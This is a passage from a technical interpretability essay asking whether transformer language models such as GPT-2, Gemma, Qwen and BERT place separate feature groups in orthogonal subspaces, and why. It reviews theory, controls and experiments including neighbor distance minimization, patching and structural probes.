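However, Park and colleagues' result depends on whitening. When they only centred the vectors and used the ordinary dot product, the cosines were no longer close to zero. We can't tell from the model's behaviour which version is right, because whitening the output vectors and making the opposite change to the final residual stream leaves every token's probability the same. When Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) presented the paper at the ICLR conference, they kept the claim that models encode hierarchy as orthogonality.

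### An explanation from word statistics

Even if the orthogonality in Gemma isn't trivial, it may have arisen for some reason other than being useful to the model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the fact that words close together in the WordNet hierarchy tend to appear near one another in text. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". On average, the association between two words falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the hierarchy.

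Such statistics determine the vectors of word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. Nava and Wyart derived the structure those vectors should have if only distance in the hierarchy mattered. In a small tree of organisms, the direction of greatest variation should treat all branches alike, the next should separate animals from plants, and the following two should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec and in Gemma's output matrix, and it was much stronger than with shuffled labels. In Gemma, the pattern held with and without whitening.

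They then repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors calculated from the fitted exponential curve alone. With separate 70% samples, the cosines were again close to zero, but not exactly. A similar result in Gemma is therefore not evidence that the model uses the hierarchy.

This favours the default view over both the sceptical view and the reader view, with some limits. Word2vec also reads its vectors, since it uses their dot products to predict neighbouring words. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the training of transformers. And this orthogonality is between a category and what distinguishes one of its subcategories, rather than between two separate feature groups like the current and previous tokens.

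### Separation by the head that writes

The sceptic has a better argument for the previous token, based on the architecture. In GPT-2 Small, a head's OV matrix can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Before training, this subspace and the token embeddings are random, so on average only 8.3% of an embedding's squared length lies in the subspace, and the cosine between an embedding and the head's copy of it is typically about 0.036. If the head learns to attend to the previous position, it will write previous-token features into a subspace that contains little of the current token's signal. This can happen before any later component reads those features.

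The separation is only partial. The token embeddings span the whole space, so a measure that ignores how much the data varies along each direction would still give the maximum overlap of 1. Only a measure that weights directions by their variance would show that the two groups are mostly separate.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, build a theory on this kind of separation. They describe the residual stream of a transformer without MLPs as a sum of embeddings, each moved by the heads that wrote it. In the running example, if we ignore information about position, the residual stream at "Lovelace" is

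e(Lovelace) + V e(Ada)

Here e(·) is a token's embedding and V is the OV matrix of the head that copied the previous token. The induction head's QK matrix contains an inverse of V, which turns the copy back into e(Ada) and discards e(Lovelace). The head can then compare e(Ada) with the current token, the second "Ada".

Musat and colleagues prove that if a network's attention and output weights start as combinations of such simple operations, training on a broad class of induction tasks will keep them in that form. But their proof assumes that the embeddings are orthogonal to one another and that each head writes to a subspace orthogonal to everything already in the residual stream. It also keeps the OV matrices fixed during training. They justify these assumptions by noting that large random projections write to nearly orthogonal subspaces. The theory therefore shows how a reader could learn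 to use a separation it did not create, but it does not show that trained language models have such a separation.

Real models also have much less room than the theory assumes. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads that each write to 64 dimensions, so they would need 9,216 dimensions to avoid overlapping, 12 times the 768 available. If their subspaces were random and every head wrote equally strongly, each of the other 143 heads would put about 8.3% of its variance into a given head's subspace. Together, they would put about 12 times as much variance there as the head itself. Overlaps that look negligible for one pair of heads can therefore add up, which creates pressure during training to reduce them below chance.

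Still, the argument weakens jake_mendel's claim that orthogonal subspaces don't arise generically. Even without training, a head that copies a group of features can write it into a nearly orthogonal subspace. The subspace then comes from the head that writes the group, not from one that reads it. The argument doesn't extend to the current token, which enters through the embedding table without passing through a head.

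### Where chance falls short

Chance doesn't explain why overlap would start high and then fall during training, as it did for the hidden processes that Shai and colleagues studied and for the two modes of inferring a task in the network trained on Markov chains.

Chance is an even less likely explanation for orthogonality in small spaces. Huang and Hahn found dot products of exactly zero between two groups that each occupied five of 12 dimensions. Two random directions in 12 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.29, and two random five-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 0.42.

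Nor can chance predict *which* features will separate, as the head did in Franco and colleagues' toy network.

### Controls

Researchers who report orthogonal subspaces should first repeat the measurement on an untrained network with the same architecture and inputs. This shows how much of the orthogonality comes from random weights and from the limited number of dimensions each head can write to. The expected overlap between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, k/d, can't replace this measurement, because an untrained network can spread information over far more dimensions than a trained one. In a 120-dimensional residual stream, the expected overlap is 0.017 for two random planes but 0.83 for two random 100-dimensional subspaces. A fair comparison uses the same number of directions before and after training.

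The second control is to shuffle the labels and estimate everything again. The shuffled categories should keep their original sizes and nesting, because Park and colleagues' results show that nesting alone can bring a cosine to zero. Estimating parent and child from separate samples then shows whether the result depends on shared words. If a high score is guaranteed, the shuffled labels will produce it too. For example, Nava and Wyart compared the leading k directions of two sets of 15 word vectors, where the chance level is k/15, so the score is 1 for any data when k is 15.

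Finally, anyone who reports an angle should state which inner product they used, and ideally also report the angle under the ordinary dot product. The tilted toy language, for example, has an overlap of 0.36 in its original coordinates and 0 after whitening, although the network is the same.

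## Whether reading a subspace requires it to be orthogonal

An attention head can read one feature group and ignore another even when the two are not orthogonal. When the articles in the toy language were tilted, the animal readings depended on the article because each readout used the animal's own direction. A component with its own weights can read "cat" along (1, 0, −0.75) instead of (1, 0, 0). The dot product of this vector is 1 with "cat", −0.5 with "dog" and "hen", and 0 with both tilted articles. The readings are then the same as with upright articles, so a head's need to read a group doesn't explain why training would make that group orthogonal to the others.

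### The cost of compensating

Let a and b be two feature directions of length 1 at an angle θ. The shortest vector that reads a and ignores b is

v = (a − cos θ · b) / sin² θ

If a and b are unit vectors at an angle θ and don't lie on the same line, some vector in their plane has a dot product of 1 with a and 0 with b. Its length is 1/sin θ. For two subspaces, the equivalent condition is linear independence, meaning they share only the zero vector.

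The longer reading vector picks up more of the residual stream's unrelated content. If we treat that content as random noise with the same variance in every direction, the variance of the noise in the reading is proportional to the squared length of v, which is 1/sin² θ.

| Angle between the directions | Length of the reading vector | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 80° | 1.02 | 1.03 |
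| 60° | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 20° | 2.92 | 8.5 |

Orthogonality therefore minimizes noise, but reading a subspace doesn't require it. The reader view needs a further premise to explain why training would produce it. Noise alone is a weak explanation when only two directions are involved, since a tilt of ten degrees adds just 3% more noise. Even a slight benefit from overlap, such as when two words often appear together, could outweigh that.

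The noise increases much more when a head has to filter out many things at once. If the other information fills m of the d dimensions, a random direction has on average m/d of its squared length inside that space, so reading it while filtering out everything else multiplies the noise by roughly d/(d − m). If other information fills 700 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the factor is about 11, even though almost every pair of directions is nearly orthogonal. If it fills all 768, no linear reader can filter it out completely.

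However, the noise in a real network consists largely of other features, so it is unlikely to be equal in all directions. The relevant angle is then the one measured after whitening the noise, and the features that are easiest to read may not be orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

Another candidate is the size of the weights, which many training procedures penalize. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues note in their Transformer Circuits Thread post on attention that penalizing the squared weights of a head's two QK factors has the same minima as penalizing the sum of the QK matrix's singular values. If a head matches one feature at the attending position with one at the candidate position, and each feature is at an angle θ to something the head must ignore, its QK matrix needs a single singular value proportional to 1/sin² θ. The penalty therefore grows as fast as the noise does, to 1.33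 times its value in the orthogonal case at 60 degrees and 8.5 times at 20.

An explicit penalty can't be the whole explanation, though. Shai and colleagues trained the main model in *Transformers learn factored representations* without weight decay, and the overlap between its factors still fell.

### How normalisation can force right angles

GPT-2, like most later language models, rescales the residual stream before each attention layer. This design is called pre-norm. In its simplest form, the network divides the vector x by its length |x|, up to a constant, so a head that reads along v receives

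(v · x) / |x|

A suitable v removes the unwanted group from the numerator, but that group still affects the denominator. The next table shows this for the toy language, using the original reading direction for upright articles and the corrected direction, (1, 0, −0.75), for tilted articles.

| Text | Squared length, upright | Reading for cat, upright | Squared length, tilted | Reading for cat, tilted |
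|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 2 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 0.56 |
| a cat | 2 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| the dog | 2 | −0.35 | 1.4 | −0.42 |
| a dog | 2 | −0.35 | 2.6 | −0.31 |

When the articles are tilted, the reading for "cat" is twice as large after "a" as after "the", even though the head gives the articles zero weight. Changing v can't fix this, because the division happens before the head receives the vector.

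In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas prove that, with pre-norm, heads can each depend on a single subspace only if the vectors within each subspace have constant length and the subspaces are mutually orthogonal. The upright toy language already has this form, with the animals on a circle and the articles at two points equally far from the origin.

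The reason for the right angle can be seen by combining the squared lengths of four texts:

|cat + the|² − |cat + a|² − |dog + the|² + |dog + a|² = 2 (cat − dog) · (the − a)

If all four lengths are equal, the left side is zero, so the direction that distinguishes the animals is orthogonal to the direction that distinguishes the articles. The theorem's conclusion is slightly stronger, that the whole vectors must be orthogonal. But a constant component shared by every animal vector could overlap with one shared by every article vector without making the length vary. These components carry no information, so the exception matters little in practice.

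This argument is the most direct support for the premise that the reader view depends on. It also covers a group that nothing reads, since an unused article would still change |x| and so disturb a head that reads only the animal. The same problem arises outside attention, because GPT-2 also normalises the vector before its MLP layers and its output matrix.

The result depends on where the normalisation happens. Menary and colleagues compare pre-norm with a design that normalises each head's query, key and value vectors, which are obtained by multiplying the residual stream by the head's matrices. Those matrices can remove the articles before the normalisation, so the articles no longer affect the length. Linear independence is enough in this design, as it is without any normalisation.

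### How much the interference matters

Interference through the length changes the scale of a reading but can't reverse its sign. At the attending position, it multiplies every candidate's score by the same factor, which makes the head's attention sharper or more diffuse without changing which candidate scores highest. At the candidate positions, the factor can differ between candidates. If the best candidate scores 10 and the runner-up 9, shrinking the first by 6% and stretching the second by 6% gives 9.4 and 9.54, and a sharply focused head switches to the wrong token. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. Larger weights don't protect against it, because they leave the ratio of the two scores unchanged.

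The researchers trained ten-layer transformers on sums such as 453 + 16 + 17 − 846 and looked for signs of these effects. With pre-norm, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median. The alternative design had a wider spread, as the theory predicts. In two further pre-norm models the figure was roughly 30%, and in one of these comparisons the two designs differed less.

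A 20% spread still allows the vectors to be considerably off from orthogonal. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.36, their sum is 17% longer than it would be at right angles, and if the cosine is −0.36, it is 20% shorter. Groups whose vectors were only 69 degrees apart could therefore pass this test.

Menary and colleagues also added random noise to the lengths of the query, key and message vectors. It took 11% noise to make 1% of sharply focused attention patterns switch to another token, but only 7.5% and 5.5% in the two other models. The model's overall accuracy was more sensitive, falling by about 10% or more with just 1% noise in every layer, mainly because of heads that spread their attention over several tokens. Training should therefore favor stable lengths. But the noise was artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not directly observe independent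 subspaces or interference between them.

Their comparison of accuracy is suggestive but hard to interpret:

| Test | Pre-norm | Normalisation after the head's matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Sums like those in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Five numbers, after training on three, four and six | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Seven to nine numbers | 66.7% | 46.8% |

The design that doesn't need orthogonal subspaces generalised worse, but the difference may be unrelated to orthogonality. Its heads also rarely focused on a single token, and the researchers didn't measure angles in either design.

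Normalisation isn't always necessary for feature groups to separate. Huang and Hahn's autoencoders, which had to read each feature along its own direction, separated theirs without it.

### Linear readers and invariant subspaces

A result by Saurez and colleagues might seem to offer a more general premise. They argue that any feature a transformer passes through a linear interface, such as an OV matrix or the output matrix, must occupy a subspace that is the same in every context. Suppose a later component reads the feature as w · h, where h is the residual stream. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, the readings must be equal, so

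w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

In this equation, the reading direction is orthogonal to whatever changes while the feature stays the same. The features themselves don't have to be orthogonal to each other. In the tilted toy language, the difference between "the dog" and "a dog" is (1.2, 0, 1.6), which is orthogonal to the corrected reading direction for "cat" even though the articles and the animals overlap by 0.36.

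The theorem therefore places no constraint on the angles between feature groups. Saurez and colleagues then measure a feature's strength by projecting onto its direction, which requires assuming that the other features are approximately orthogonal to it. They also leave out features that act through the QK matrix, which an induction head uses for matching.

### Generalising to unseen combinations

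Even if a suitable reading direction exists, training has to find it, usually from examples that cover only some combinations of features. This could be another premise for the claim that reading a subspace requires it to be orthogonal.

In the earlier two-dimensional toy language, "cat" is at (1, 0), "dog" is at (−1, 0), and the articles are either upright or tilted to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). A linear classifier learns to distinguish cats from dogs on three of the four texts, then classifies the fourth. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides.

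| Text left out of training | Prediction with upright articles | Prediction with tilted articles |
|---|---|---|
| the cat | cat | cat |
| a dog | dog | dog |
| a cat | cat | dog |
| the dog | dog | cat |

If "a cat" is missing, the examples nearest to each other are "the cat" and "the dog", and the widest-margin boundary lies halfway between them. With tilted articles, this puts "a cat" on the dog side. There is a boundary that ignores the article and classifies all four texts correctly, but training on these three doesn't find it. If the missing text is "the cat" or "a dog", the widest-margin boundary happens to run parallel to the article direction, so the prediction is right.

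In this example, the errors disappear once the angle between the groups exceeds 60 degrees. Between 60 and 90 degrees, the classifier's confidence still depends on which text was missing. All four training sets lead to the same boundary only at 90 degrees.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a general version for any number of two-valued concepts. It considers linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on two kinds of subsets of the combinations. One kind contains just over half of all combinations, and the other contains a starting combination plus one variation for each concept. If the classifiers from every subset of one kind get all combinations right and assign the same probabilities, each representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference vectors for separate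 concepts must be orthogonal.

This result depends largely on requiring identical probabilities, as the range between 60 and 90 degrees shows. The researchers call that requirement an idealization. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds a weaker requirement. If the representation is a sum of linearly independent vectors, examples of two combinations per concept value are enough to learn a linear classifier that handles all the rest. Correct generalisation therefore does not require right angles if the examples are suitable.

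Uselis and colleagues also measured angles in image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. The average cosine between directions for different concepts, such as shape and colour, was between 0.09 and 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Training had therefore made the directions closer to orthogonal, but not exactly so. Models that classified more unseen combinations correctly also had representations closer to a sum of one vector per concept. That correlation is with additivity, so it doesn't show that more nearly orthogonal directions led to better generalisation.

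Their theorem describes what a fixed network must look like for many retrained classifiers to succeed on it. In practice, the network and its readers usually learn together from one dataset, a case the researchers list as an open problem. When they trained networks from scratch on artificial data, orthogonality emerged, especially with many concepts. This suggests that gradient descent on incomplete data generally pushes networks toward orthogonality. This pressure still acts through a linear reader, but the reader can be an output layer, so attention heads have no special role in the argument.

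### One head can serve several subspaces

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies transformers that have to track several independent hidden factors. The factors occupied orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, but the heads didn't always divide up the work by factor. Some heads specialized in one factor, some combined to update one factor, and others contributed to several. If attention heads created the orthogonal subspaces, one might instead expect each subspace to have its own head.

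This freedom exists because the contributions of all heads add up. Let A_h(t, s) be the attention that head h at position t pays to position s, let W_h be its OV matrix, and let P_n be the projection onto the subspace of factor n. The information about factor n that arrives from position s is

Σ_h A_h(t, s) P_n W_h x_s

Accurate prediction determines this sum but not the individual terms. Suppose factor 1 requires weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two earlier positions, while factor 2 requires 0.8 and 0.2. Two specialized heads could use these weights, but head 1 could instead use 0.7 and 0.3 while head 2 still uses 0.8 and 0.2. If head 1 writes information about factor 1 with a strength of 2 and head 2 does so with a strength of −1, the combined weights for factor 1 are 0.6 and 0.4, as required. Head 2 then contributes to both factors, and head 1's attention weights don't match those required by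 either factor.

The arrangement that emerges depends on the hidden processes, the number of heads and the course of training. For example, if the relevance of past tokens fades at the same rate for two factors, one attention pattern can serve both. The paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention to recover the contribution to each factor when individual heads are hard to interpret. It combines the attention patterns with what the OV matrices write.

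Language models also show signs of sharing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention weights into simpler components and finds that most query and key components have some weight in every head, but it treats this as only weak evidence of distributed computation, since a nonzero weight may do little. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) cites earlier findings that the key and value matrices of different heads are highly correlated and use overlapping subspaces. Conversely, *Beyond Components* reports several independent computations within a single head, which it separates along the singular vectors of the head's matrices. Those vectors are orthogonal by construction, so their angles are not evidence about the angles between features.

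However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the components that matter for different tasks and found that those shared by several tasks were overwhelmingly MLP blocks. Attention heads appeared mainly among the components specific to one task. A head specific to one task can still handle several feature groups within it, so this result doesn't support the idea of one head per subspace.

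An analyst therefore can't infer from an orthogonal subspace that some head is dedicated to it, or from a head with a confusing attention pattern that the features it reads are mixed together. The view that features get separate subspaces because something reads them is still tenable if the reader is taken to be the heads and the output matrix together. In the example with two factors, head 2 has to write one factor with a strength of −1 and the other with 1, so its OV matrix must act on them differently. Linear independence is enough for that, so any pressure towards orthogonality has to come from noise, weight size, normalisation or the need to generalise.

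## What trained language models show

Researchers chose the features for the autoencoders and small transformers, but they have no list of the features in a trained language model. Huang and Hahn found subspaces in GPT-2 Small using a method called neighbor distance minimization.

### Finding subspaces without labels

The method starts with a large collection of activations from one layer. It rotates them with a matrix R and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, each of which is a subspace. For every activation, it finds the nearest other activation within each block, ignoring all coordinates outside that block. Training then adjusts R to make these distances small:

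minimize Σ_s (average distance to the nearest neighbour in block s), subject to RᵀR = I

The toy language with three animals and two upright articles shows why this can work. If one block is the animals' plane and the other is the articles' line, "the cat" and "a cat" fall on the same point in the plane, and "the cat" and "the dog" fall on the same point on the line. Every text therefore has a neighbour at distance zero in each block. If the first block instead consists of the second and third coordinates, it mixes animals with articles, and the six texts fall on six different points, each 0.87 from its nearest neighbour.

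The objective also has an interpretation in terms of information. The total correlation of the blocks measures how much they reveal about one another:

C = H(block 1) + … + H(block S) − H(all blocks together)

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that researchers can estimate from nearest-neighbour distances. Smaller distances within the blocks mean lower entropies in the first terms, and a rotation leaves the last term unchanged, so the total correlation falls.

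Training R doesn't determine how large the blocks should be. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn start with blocks of 32 dimensions. At regular intervals, they estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and divide it by the pair's combined number of dimensions. They merge pairs that score above a threshold and continue training until none do. On toy autoencoders with known feature groups, this procedure recovered the groups' subspaces exactly or almost exactly.

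The constraint RᵀR = I is necessary because training could otherwise reduce every distance by shrinking the activations. But it also forces the blocks to be orthogonal.

If the articles in the toy language are tilted to (0.6, 0, 0.8) and its opposite, one possible division puts the article line in one block and everything at right angles to it in the other. The average distance is then 0.3, compared with 1.06 for a division that keeps the animals' own plane. If training settled on the first division, the animal and article blocks would have an overlap of 0, although the true overlap is 0.36, and the article block would also contain some information about the animal. The remaining distance could in principle hint at the tilt, but activations in real models always leave some distance, so it doesn't reveal the angle.

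### Five tests in GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn applied the method after the fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, which gave 11, 11, 12 and 13 blocks. They then checked whether each block held a distinct kind of information, using two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out the model's internal steps.

One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year after 1732. For each test, the researchers ran the model on a changed sentence, copied the content of one block into the original run, and measured how much the answer changed. If a single block holds the relevant information, copying that block should change the answer a lot, and copying any other should barely change it.

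The first test concerns the previous token. An induction head at the second "John" finds "went" because the token before it is "John". The researchers swapped "Mary" and "John" in the first clause and copied one block at a time at the words that follow the two names. Copying one block reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 3.60 in log-odds, while copying the next most important block reduced it by 0.03.

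Huang and Hahn summarized such results with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if all blocks have the same effect, and 10/11, or 0.91, if one of 11 blocks has the whole effect. They considered scores above 0.6 satisfactory. They also calculated the score after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions, because one very large block could otherwise raise the score by holding most of the information of every kind.

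For comparison, they clustered sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and turned the clusters into orthogonal subspaces. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active features in a large dictionary.

| Information | After layer | Score for neighbor distance blocks | Per dimension | Score for feature clusters | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
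| Position of the repeated name's first mention, read at its second mention | 7 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| The same position, read at the last word | 9 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| The repeated name, read at the last word | 9 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Last two digits of the starting year | 10 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The clusters had higher raw scores in two of the five tests, but the neighbor distance blocks scored higher per dimension in all five. Averaged over the tests and the three versions of the score (raw, per dimension, and adjusted for variance), the blocks scored 0.71, the clusters 0.56, and a random rotation 0.21.

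The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because Huang and Hahn chose the settings that scored best on these same tests. Across the 24 combinations they tried, the average score ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. Even the lowest is far above the score of a random rotation, though below that of the best clusters.

The random rotation controls for the choice of subspaces, since it divides the same trained model in a different way. Controlling for the effect of training would require an untrained network.

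The tests also provide little evidence about why the subspaces formed. All five use information that some component is known to read, so there is no unread feature group for comparison. In the first four, later attention heads read it. The fifth is slightly more informative because, by the tenth layer, heads have finished moving the year to the last position, and in the known circuit only MLPs use it after that. Copying one block still reduced the probability of correct years by 0.30, compared with 0.05 for the next block. The reader explanation fits this result better if MLPs count as readers too. But the block also holds other information that induction heads have copied, such as parts of words, and heads in the last two layers could read the block for other purposes.

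### An illusion in subspace patching

Patching, the copying used in these tests, can make the model appear to use a subspace when it doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023.

Suppose a model's activations vary only along a horizontal axis, which no later part of the model reads. A later part does read the vertical axis, but the vertical coordinate is always zero. Two inputs produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If a researcher copies the component along the diagonal from the second run into the first, the activation becomes (0, −1). The vertical coordinate is now −1 instead of its usual 0, so the output changes. The diagonal therefore appears important, although the variation along it normally comes only from information the model doesn't use.

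In an appendix, Huang and Hahn give three reasons why this is unlikely to explain their results. First, the components along the two diagonals in the example determine each other, so their mutual information is very high, and a method that reduces mutual information would choose the horizontal and vertical axes instead. Second, they patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Third, they checked separately what the blocks contained.

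The first argument is strongest when the blocks are independent, but in GPT-2 they are only partly independent. For example, several blocks contain information about the current token, so replacing one of them can still produce a combination that doesn't normally occur. In the previous-token test, however, one block had more than a hundred times the effect of any other, and a separate inspection found that this block encoded the previous token. An illusion is unlikely to explain both results.

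### What the blocks contain

Huang and Hahn collected about 1.2 million activations from 4,000 texts. They took one activation, found others that pointed in a similar direction within a given block, and looked for what the corresponding texts had in common. For the token "a" in a passage about releasing work "under a different licence", one block matched it with other occurrences of "a", another with tokens that followed "under", a third with tokens at about the same position in the text, and a fourth with passages about licences and permission.

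They interpreted all 11 blocks after the fifth layer this way:

| Content | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| The last few tokens (five blocks, one of them mostly the exact current token) | 128, 128, 96, 96, 64 |
| Previous token | 64 |
| Whether the current token has occurred before | 64 |
| Position in the text | 32 |
| Topic | 32 |
| No clear interpretation (two blocks) | 32, 32 |

The five blocks for recent tokens take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, so the current token doesn't have one subspace to itself. This is partly because the merging rule, with a threshold of 0.04 per dimension, lets two blocks of 128 dimensions share about 10 nats of information without merging. Identifying one of 50,000 equally common tokens takes 10.8 nats, so two large blocks can both contain most of the information about the current token and still count as separate.

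Information about the previous token comes closer to the ideal of one group in one subspace. Its block has 64 dimensions, the most that a single head in GPT-2 Small can write to. This fits the sceptic's argument that the head copying the previous token confines this information to a small subspace, whatever reads it later. But the match could be a coincidence, because block sizes are multiples of 32 and more than one head copies previous tokens.

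The topic block is more useful for separating the two views. A model can use the topic to predict which words are likely without comparing positions, so the MLPs and the output matrix could read it directly. An orthogonal topic subspace that no attention head read would be evidence against the narrow reader view. A topic block also appears after the tenth layer, where only two layers of attention heads remain, and it has 64 dimensions there instead of 32. However, Huang and Hahn did not trace which components read the topic block, and their method required the subspaces to be orthogonal.

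The unexplained blocks may hold information that nothing reads. In one block, nearly all activations point in a similar direction and differ mainly in length. The length is usually small in the middle of a word and reaches about 2,000 at the end-of-text marker.

A block that is hard to interpret may still have a reader. Patching an equally opaque block after the ninth layer had the largest effect in the test of the name's position at the last word, 2.31 compared with 0.78 for the next block. Huang and Hahn suggest that this block might be a general signal that keeps heads from attending to part of the context. Other unexplained blocks may be leftovers, since the method has to assign all 768 dimensions to some block. Huang and Hahn also mention insufficient training and their assumption of orthogonality as possible reasons they could not interpret these blocks.

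### Stored knowledge and context in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied the method to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, two open models with roughly ten to twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. No detailed account of these models' internal steps was available, so they set up a conflict between two sources of information.

A prompt contains the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the unfinished sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can complete it with "Physics" from stored knowledge or "Literature" from the context. If an invented name replaces both mentions of Planck, the model can draw only on the context. Replacing only the first mention leaves it only stored knowledge, because the context is then about someone else.

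Qwen normally gave the answer from the context about 60% of the time. When the researchers patched one 256-dimensional block with activations from the prompt that used the invented name twice, the rate rose to 100%. Patching the same block from the other altered prompt had almost no effect. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern, affecting only the use of context. Gemma also had blocks that affected the use of one source but hardly affected the other. With other ways of dividing the space, including a random rotation, blocks that affected the use of one source tended to affect the other too.

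These results suggest that the method finds meaningful divisions in larger models. However, the researchers caution that the blocks may not contain the knowledge itself. For example, a block could instead record that a name has appeared before, which would help the model look up the answer in the context.

Two of the blocks in Qwen raise the same question as the current and previous tokens about how separate subspaces arise. The 256-dimensional block seems to hold information about the person at the current position, such as that they are an economist. The other seems to hold the same kind of information about the most recently recognized person, even at later words such as "Prize". Huang and Hahn suggest that MLPs retrieve this information and attention heads then copy it to later positions. If so, the copies could end up in a different subspace simply because the heads wrote them there.

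In Qwen, many blocks already had low mutual information when the researchers divided up the model's original coordinates without rotating them. Those nearly independent blocks did not separate stored knowledge from context nearly as well as the rotated ones, so independence alone doesn't make a subspace meaningful.

### Syntax and word categories in BERT

If attention heads keep feature groups apart, the separation might disappear after the last attention layer. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, report something like this in BERT-large, a 24-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words.

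They trained probes to predict how far apart two words are in a tree. One tree gave the grammatical structure of the sentence. Another was WordNet, in which "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "idea". Other probes predicted distances in word position and, as a control, in random trees. If h_i and h_j are the activations at two words, the predicted distance is

|d ⊙ Vᵀ(h_i − h_j)|²

The matrix V rotates the activations and is the same for every task. Each task has its own vector d, which multiplies each rotated coordinate by a separate weight. During training, most of these weights fell almost to zero, so the researchers could count how many of the 1,024 dimensions each task used. Unlike neighbor distance minimization, this method allows two kinds of information to share dimensions.

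The next table gives the results for the 16th layer. The last column is the number of shared dimensions we would expect if each task's dimensions were chosen at random.

| Tasks | Dimensions used | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and word categories | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Grammar and position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Word categories and position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
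| Grammar and random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |

Grammar and word categories shared no dimensions, fewer than chance predicts, so the size of the space doesn't explain their separation. Grammar and position shared more than chance predicts. Limisiewicz and Mareček explain that overlap by noting that a word's position often reveals its grammatical links. This fits the earlier finding that an autoencoder can benefit from giving correlated features similar directions. The chance prediction is only a rough baseline, because the probes learned the rotation and the weights together.

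Grammar and word categories were also separate in the sixth layer. The separation was weaker in the first layer and almost gone in the last.

The reader view predicts the result for the last layer, since no attention head follows that layer. But the last layer also has a different task, because its activations have to help the output layer score possible words. Both grammar and meaning affect how well a word fits, and the network no longer needs to keep them separately recoverable, so it may combine them into a prediction. This explanation still depends on what reads the activations, but it gives attention heads no special role.

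The probe itself could also contribute. Probes for random trees used more dimensions than those for any other task, probably because they had to memorize the trees. If the last layer represents grammar or word categories less clearly, a probe might similarly pick up extra dimensions that have little to do with either.

The first layer is harder to explain under a simple version of the reader view, because the separation there is weaker than in the middle of the network even though 23 layers of attention heads follow it. BERT may not have computed much grammar by then. Under the default view, it is similarly hard to explain why a separation that training produced would disappear at the end of the network.

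Neighbor distance minimization has not settled this question for GPT-2, because Huang and Hahn avoided the last layer. They suspected that a large "output subspace" would dominate there and make the results uninteresting.

### Angles between attention heads

The angles between the subspaces that different attention heads read may also be evidence. Pendharkar (2026), in *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention*, states that these subspaces are at principal angles of 70 to 85 degrees in trained transformers. Principal angles compare two subspaces one pair of directions at a time, starting with the closest pair. The paper uses this range to justify a theorem about approximately orthogonal heads, but it names no model, measurement or source for the range.

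Angles of 70 to 85 degrees are roughly what would be expected by chance, so even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that training pushed the heads apart. Between two random head-sized subspaces in GPT-2 Small, the smallest principal angle is the 56 degrees mentioned earlier, and the average is about 76. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and heads that read 128-dimensional subspaces, the angles between random subspaces range from about 70 to 90 degrees.

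These angles are also between the directions that heads read, which may not be the directions of feature groups. For example, two heads that both read the previous token could read nearly the same subspace, even if that subspace is orthogonal to those of all other features.

### Features with several dimensions

Engels and colleagues (2024) looked for multi-dimensional features directly by clustering the features of sparse autoencoders, and found subspaces in language models for days of the week and months of the year. Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their own feature groups corresponds to one such feature.

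These clusters are weak evidence that separate groups are orthogonal, because the clustering puts directions with high cosines together and so tends to leave low cosines between clusters. When Huang and Hahn adapted the method for their comparison, they also removed from each new cluster any component that lay in the subspaces they had already chosen. This made the subspaces exactly orthogonal, whatever the angles between the original clusters.

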